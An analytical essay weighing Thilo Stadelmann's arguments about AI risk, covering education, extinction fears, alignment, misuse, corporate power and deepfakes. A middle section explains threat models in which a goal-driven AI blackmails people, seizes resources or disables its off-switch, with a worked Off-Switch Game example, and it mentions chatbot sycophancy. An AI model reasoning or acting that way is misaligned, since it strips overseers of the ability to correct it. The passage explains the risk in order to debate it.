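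Students can use AI to prepare for spoken exams too, as a lecturer at Stadelmann's university found. According to ZHAW, most of Jeannette Philipp's students were preparing their compulsory persuasive speech with AI and learning it by heart. She now gives them a choice of two topics on the day of the exam and an hour to prepare without AI. For five years, another lecturer, Rainer Gabriel, has let students use anything on the internet in exams. He calls testing knowledge in this way "a bit of a farce" because marks have risen so much in the last two years, with many of them perfect.

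Stadelmann is more worried about motivation than about cheating. He writes that learning hurts, and asks why students should put themselves through it when they can get a finished answer with a few keystrokes. He thinks this may be the greatest challenge AI poses to society, and compares the technology to a substance that can be both a medicine and a drug. He proposes character education, with more ethics, philosophy and "spirituelle Ressourcen" (spiritual resources) in the curriculum, and perhaps AI as a coach that helps people overcome their reluctance. He cites no evidence that this would work. Philipp's hour without AI depends much less on her students' characters, since they have to write the speech themselves whether they feel motivated or not.

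## His case against fear of AI, and the replies

Stadelmann worries much more about people who stop making an effort than about machines wiping out humanity. In 2023 he told Livenet that the idea of AI gaining consciousness and exterminating humanity was "Science Fiction und lächerlich" (science fiction and ridiculous). He said he never hears a technical argument from the pessimists, only a low opinion of life, in which higher forms always exterminate lower ones.

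He concludes that how people see a future with AI depends on their worldview, not on science, so optimists have as much right to spread hope as pessimists have to spread fear. His own hope comes from his Christian faith. He alludes to the parable in which wheat grows among the weeds, and says that a loving God ultimately has good plans for the world. People still have to decide how to use AI. Drug companies, for example, could use it to develop medicines for small groups of patients that would normally cost too much.

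Hope and gloom don't change how likely extinction is, though hope may well get more done than dread. If science can't settle the matter, it is odd to call one side of it ridiculous. To justify doing so, Stadelmann needs a technical argument of his own, and the one he offers is that language models imitate intelligence without understanding.

He was more careful at a political lunch in Thun in January 2024. Livenet quotes him as saying that "im Moment" (at the moment) no scientific facts came close to justifying such fears. He added that the more good people use AI for good, the less the prophets of doom will turn out to be right. This implies that the outcome depends partly on what people do, and most of those who warn about AI agree.

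### Kasparov's nerves

Stadelmann opened his TEDxZHAW talk with the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue. In the first game, a bug made the computer play a random move. Kasparov took it for a sign of higher intelligence, lost his composure and eventually lost the match. Stadelmann concludes that Kasparov lost because of his fears rather than the machine's abilities.

The story, which he takes from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, is a good warning against reading too much into strange output. It leaves out that Kasparov won that first game and that Deep Blue still had to play well enough to profit from his nerves. Kasparov overestimated the machine of 1997, but anyone who concluded that people would keep winning was wrong within about ten years. Chess programs are now so strong that even a calm grandmaster has no chance against them.

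### The philosophy behind the fear

Since 2024 Stadelmann has called the bleak worldview TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a bundle of philosophies common in the technology industry. They include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. He says adherents regard people as information processors on decaying hardware, so nothing prevents machines from matching and then overtaking them. In his slides for the Faraday Institute in Cambridge, he blames existential fears on an "exaggerated fantasy of feasibility".

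His main example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said in the talk that the letter rested on worldview and "not on a single technical argument". The letter is short and consists largely of rhetorical questions, but its first footnote cites technical work, including Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Richard Ngo's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

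His complaint fits a later statement better. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) reported that some 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their statement was a single sentence and gave no reasons.

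In his German chapter, Stadelmann also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, as a drastic example of this faith. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays extrapolate from the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. That growth may slow down, but nobody needs a particular view of human dignity to make the extrapolation or to dispute it.

TESCREAL doesn't explain very well who is afraid, either. One in three people in Switzerland fears that AI will end humanity, according to a November 2025 Tages-Anzeiger headline in a list of press coverage kept by MCI, a media research group at the University of Zurich. Few of these people can be transhumanists. They may have picked up the fear from films, as Stadelmann suggests, but extinction would be terrible on almost any worldview. Someone who believes in the worth of every human being has more reason than most to want it ruled out.

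Christian ethics can also lead to a different conclusion from Stadelmann's. Peter G. Kirchschlaeger, who teaches theological ethics in Lucerne, spoke to the Tages-Anzeiger in September 2026 about the ethical dangers of AI. He explained why warning against AI is not scaremongering, according to the University of Lucerne's notice *Where's the 'AI' Greta?* (2026). The notice puts "AI" in quotation marks and adds "so-called", and Stadelmann dislikes the name too. Kirchschlaeger was discussing ethical dangers in general, so he may well agree with Stadelmann about extinction.

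Stadelmann suspects that some companies spread fear of AI because it is good for business. He may be right, but companies can also profit from denying the dangers. One of his sources for calling extinction fears "ridiculous" is an article about the heads of AI at Meta, which was giving away powerful models for anyone to adapt.

### From consciousness to superintelligence

In his Berlin slides from April 2023, Stadelmann admitted that language models are hard to bind to rules, because they draw their answers from probabilities. He listed this among their fundamental limits and noted that developers treated it only from the outside. The admission is missing from his later talks. In July 2023, Schlangenotto reported that Stadelmann considered alignment, or bringing ever stronger systems into line with human values, much more important than machine consciousness. He thought AI would be "absolutely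 safe" if people developed it on the principle that it must serve them. But developers also have to know how to put that principle into practice, and by his own account in April, they were treating the problem only from the outside.

By 2025 consciousness had largely disappeared from his argument. In *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, published in Public Money & Management, Stadelmann (2025) assesses ten commonly cited risks. He writes that existential threats depend entirely on the assumption that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence is imminent, and he sees no plausible scientific path to either. He therefore calls these threats "purely hypothetical" and says they must not drive current policy. He treats AI as a "normal technology", a term from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually and remain under human control.

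This is a better argument than the one about consciousness, because evidence could disprove it. His conclusion has hardly changed, though. The lecture topics that Premium Speakers advertised in 2026 still list human extinction among the "currently fashionable" doomsday scenarios.

### A danger without consciousness

Stadelmann recommends a book that contains the technical argument he says he never hears. It is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell and Peter Norvig, which his chapter calls the definitive textbook on AI. In the introduction to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig imagine a chess program whose only objective is to win and which can reason and act beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power. They point out that this behaviour would follow logically from the objective and would not be a sign of madness. The program wouldn't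 need to hate its opponent or be aware of anything to act this way.

The general argument starts from the difficulty of writing down everything people care about, which means a system may end up pursuing something its developers didn't intend. A capable enough system can work out that almost any objective is easier to achieve if it keeps running, controls more resources and prevents people from changing the objective. Its developers might then notice their mistake but be unable to correct it.

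Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed part of this mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action that is worth u to a person, but it doesn't know u. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows u and chooses sensibly, waiting is at least as good as the better of the other two options:

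E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that u is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. A robot that is certain u is +10 expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to keep the switch working, even if it is wrong about u. If it also believes that the person sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it expects a better result from disabling the switch. Future systems may not resemble this robot, but the argument is technical and doesn't depend on a low opinion of life.

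Russell's view is closer to Stadelmann's than one might expect. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that the AI investment bubble had a 75% chance of bursting, because revenue from today's capabilities couldn't justify the spending. In the remaining 25% of cases, he expects breakthroughs that would leave the world with systems more powerful than people and no way to control them. Russell considers that chance too high to ignore, whereas Stadelmann advises governments to leave such scenarios out of their decisions.

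Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is far more certain than Russell. In acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten“* (2025), he says that a superintelligence built with methods even roughly like today's would end all life on Earth. His claim is about a machine nobody has built, and it doesn't depend on ChatGPT becoming conscious.

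Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of business informatics in Vienna, shares Stadelmann's doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence soon. In Profil's *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), she complains that none of the "gurus" has explained what in their data points to one. Her complaint is fair, because the examples of the chess program and the off-switch show what could go wrong with a very capable system, but not when such a system will exist.

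The claim that the fear comes from not knowing the technology is harder to defend. In *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, Heil interviews Karl von Wendt about uncontrollable AI, and von Wendt names Geoffrey Hinton and Russell among those who have warned of it. Hinton's reputation as one of the founders of modern AI doesn't make him right, but his warning can hardly come from ignorance of neural networks or from how films portray them.

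### What the evidence shows so far

Stadelmann's own policy article contains a mild example of a system that does something its developers didn't want. He writes that training chatbots on what people prefer makes them "sycophantic", and therefore "catastrophic" as counsellors for serious mental health problems. The developers presumably wanted helpful answers, but they also got flattery because people like it.

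This supports only the first step of the argument, that developers may not get the objective they intended. It doesn't show that a chatbot would resist correction or try to gain more resources.

Estimates of the risk are even weaker evidence. Russell told Handelsblatt that the AI companies themselves put the chance of extinction, if they reach their goal, at 10% to 50%, depending on whom one asks. These figures are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to calculate them from. Stadelmann has a point here, because a person's general outlook probably affects such judgements. The figures also concern systems that the companies are still trying to build, so Russell could accept Stadelmann's statement to his TEDx audience that "the AI you fear does not exist".

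They differ on how to deal with a danger that is still hypothetical. In the policy article, Stadelmann wants governments to monitor the evidence on longer-term risks but ignore these risks in practice as long as they appear hypothetical. Swiss nuclear power stations have to withstand an earthquake of a strength expected once in 10,000 years, although none has ever experienced one. The cases aren't the same, because geologists can study the traces of earlier earthquakes. Still, a hypothetical risk can justify some precautions, especially if the only proof would be the disaster itself.

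Somebody also has to collect the evidence Stadelmann wants governments to monitor. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about rules that would force companies to be more open, and warns that insisting on evidence before acting can make the necessary information harder to get. A duty to publish safety tests would fit his approach, because it doesn't assume that superintelligence is coming.

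### Bad actors and powerful companies

Stadelmann accepts that people will use AI to cheat and do harm, as they have with every invention since fire and the wheel. But he told Livenet that the mere possibility of misuse certainly won't double the number of bad people.

He is probably right about the number, but total harm also depends on how much each of them can do. If N people each make a attempts, a share p of the attempts succeeds and each success causes damage d, the total is

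H = N × a × p × d.

If AI lets each fraudster make ten times as many attempts, and each attempt is half as likely to succeed, the same number of fraudsters will do five times as much damage. AI may also help people who already had bad intentions but lacked the skill to act on them. For an attack that could kill thousands, the most capable attacker matters more than the average one.

Stadelmann concedes part of this in his chapter. People have forged things for as long as there have been originals, he writes, but the scale is changing because anyone can now produce professional-looking fakes cheaply. Defenders have the same tools, and AI can help detect and filter fakes. In the policy article he writes, without giving a source, that the arms race between criminals and law enforcement "currently seems reasonably balanced".

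His view of corporate power has become more critical over time. In July 2023, Schlangenotto reported him saying that all digital tools concentrate power to some extent, and that power can do a great deal of good. In his Berlin slides, he had already warned that the need for data and computing power leaves few suppliers in a winner-takes-all market. When asked in Thun whether AI would lead to a monopoly of opinion, he placed ChatGPT's answers "links der Mitte" (left of centre) and said this was why people needed several providers. In the policy article, he goes further and calls for regulators and tax authorities to look at the industry's business models, and for states to use public money to secure domestic or open-source alternatives.

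AlpineAI sells such an alternative to Swiss public authorities. The accepted manuscript gives only Stadelmann's university affiliation and says he co-founded "several organizations in the digital space", without naming AlpineAI. Readers of an article about procurement should know that its author has a commercial interest in the subject, though public bodies may still have good reasons to avoid depending on a few American companies.

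In his chapter, Stadelmann compares AI to road traffic to argue for regulating business models instead of the technology. He writes that early traffic laws, which limited fast driving to main roads and required vehicle approval and driving licences, reflected the kind of world people wanted to live in. These examples count against his argument, because vehicle approval regulates the technology before anyone may drive it on a public road, a driving licence regulates the user, and neither has much to do with how carmakers earn their money.

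Karsten Donnay, professor of digital democracy at the University of Zurich, holds a similar view. He says in Netzwoche's *Wie Bevölkerung, Unternehmen und Politik die KI-Zukunft gestalten können* (2026) that technology is neutral at first and that people make of it what they want. For him, this raises the question of where society wants to set limits, which he thinks still has to be discussed. Stadelmann, by contrast, tends to start by encouraging people to use AI. According to Netzwoche, large parts of the population reject a future in which AI is everywhere.

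Philipp Theisohn, a professor of literature in Zurich, is much more alarmed than Stadelmann. In the interview *Mit KI füttern wir eine kleine Kaste*, he says that AI feeds a small caste that has little interest in democracy, and he sees an immense risk of fascism. Stadelmann also fears monopolies, but he expects regulation and public procurement to deal with them. If Theisohn is right that AI companies are close to political power, at least in the United States, the governments that would have to regulate them may not want to.

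### Fakes, trust and friendship

Stadelmann expects a good result even from perfect fakes. In 2023 he told Livenet that if AI can produce any text, picture or video at the press of a button, people ought to distrust all media, including reports from wars. But he hoped they would then stop taking information from everywhere and choose more carefully whom to listen to. He called this a "Renaissance des Vertrauens" (renaissance of trust), in which genuine human relationships would matter more. In the chapter he writes that people learn quickly and can't stand feeling deceived. In the policy article he therefore ranks misinformation, apart from criminal offences, as a lesser public concern.

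Some calm about fakes is justified, because a flood of them does little damage if few people see or believe them. Jungherr (2023) treats the reach of disinformation and its effects as separate questions in *Wirkpotenzial und Reichweite von digitaler Desinformation*. But Stadelmann offers no evidence that distrust will make people more selective. They may also start to dismiss genuine recordings, which helps anyone caught on camera. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

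Personal relationships can't replace news media, since a trusted friend in Winterthur usually knows no more about a distant war than anyone else. Fraudsters also exploit these relationships, and were phoning pensioners and posing as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning. Stadelmann said in Thun that three seconds of recording are enough to fake a voice almost perfectly, and a familiar voice makes the trick more convincing. People who trust only their family will have to check who is calling by hanging up and calling back on a number they know.

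His hope also assumes that people will prefer each other's company to a machine's. The renaissance of trust depends on people's anger at being fooled, but someone who chats with an AI companion presumably knows it is a machine and so has not been fooled.

Stadelmann worries more about people who let a machine decide for them. In his TEDx talk he imagined people asking an AI what to eat, what job to train for and whom to marry, and he considers such voluntary dependence a major risk. His remedy is a firm sense of one's own worth and dignity. That may help people who feel intimidated by a machine more than it helps lonely people who enjoy its company.
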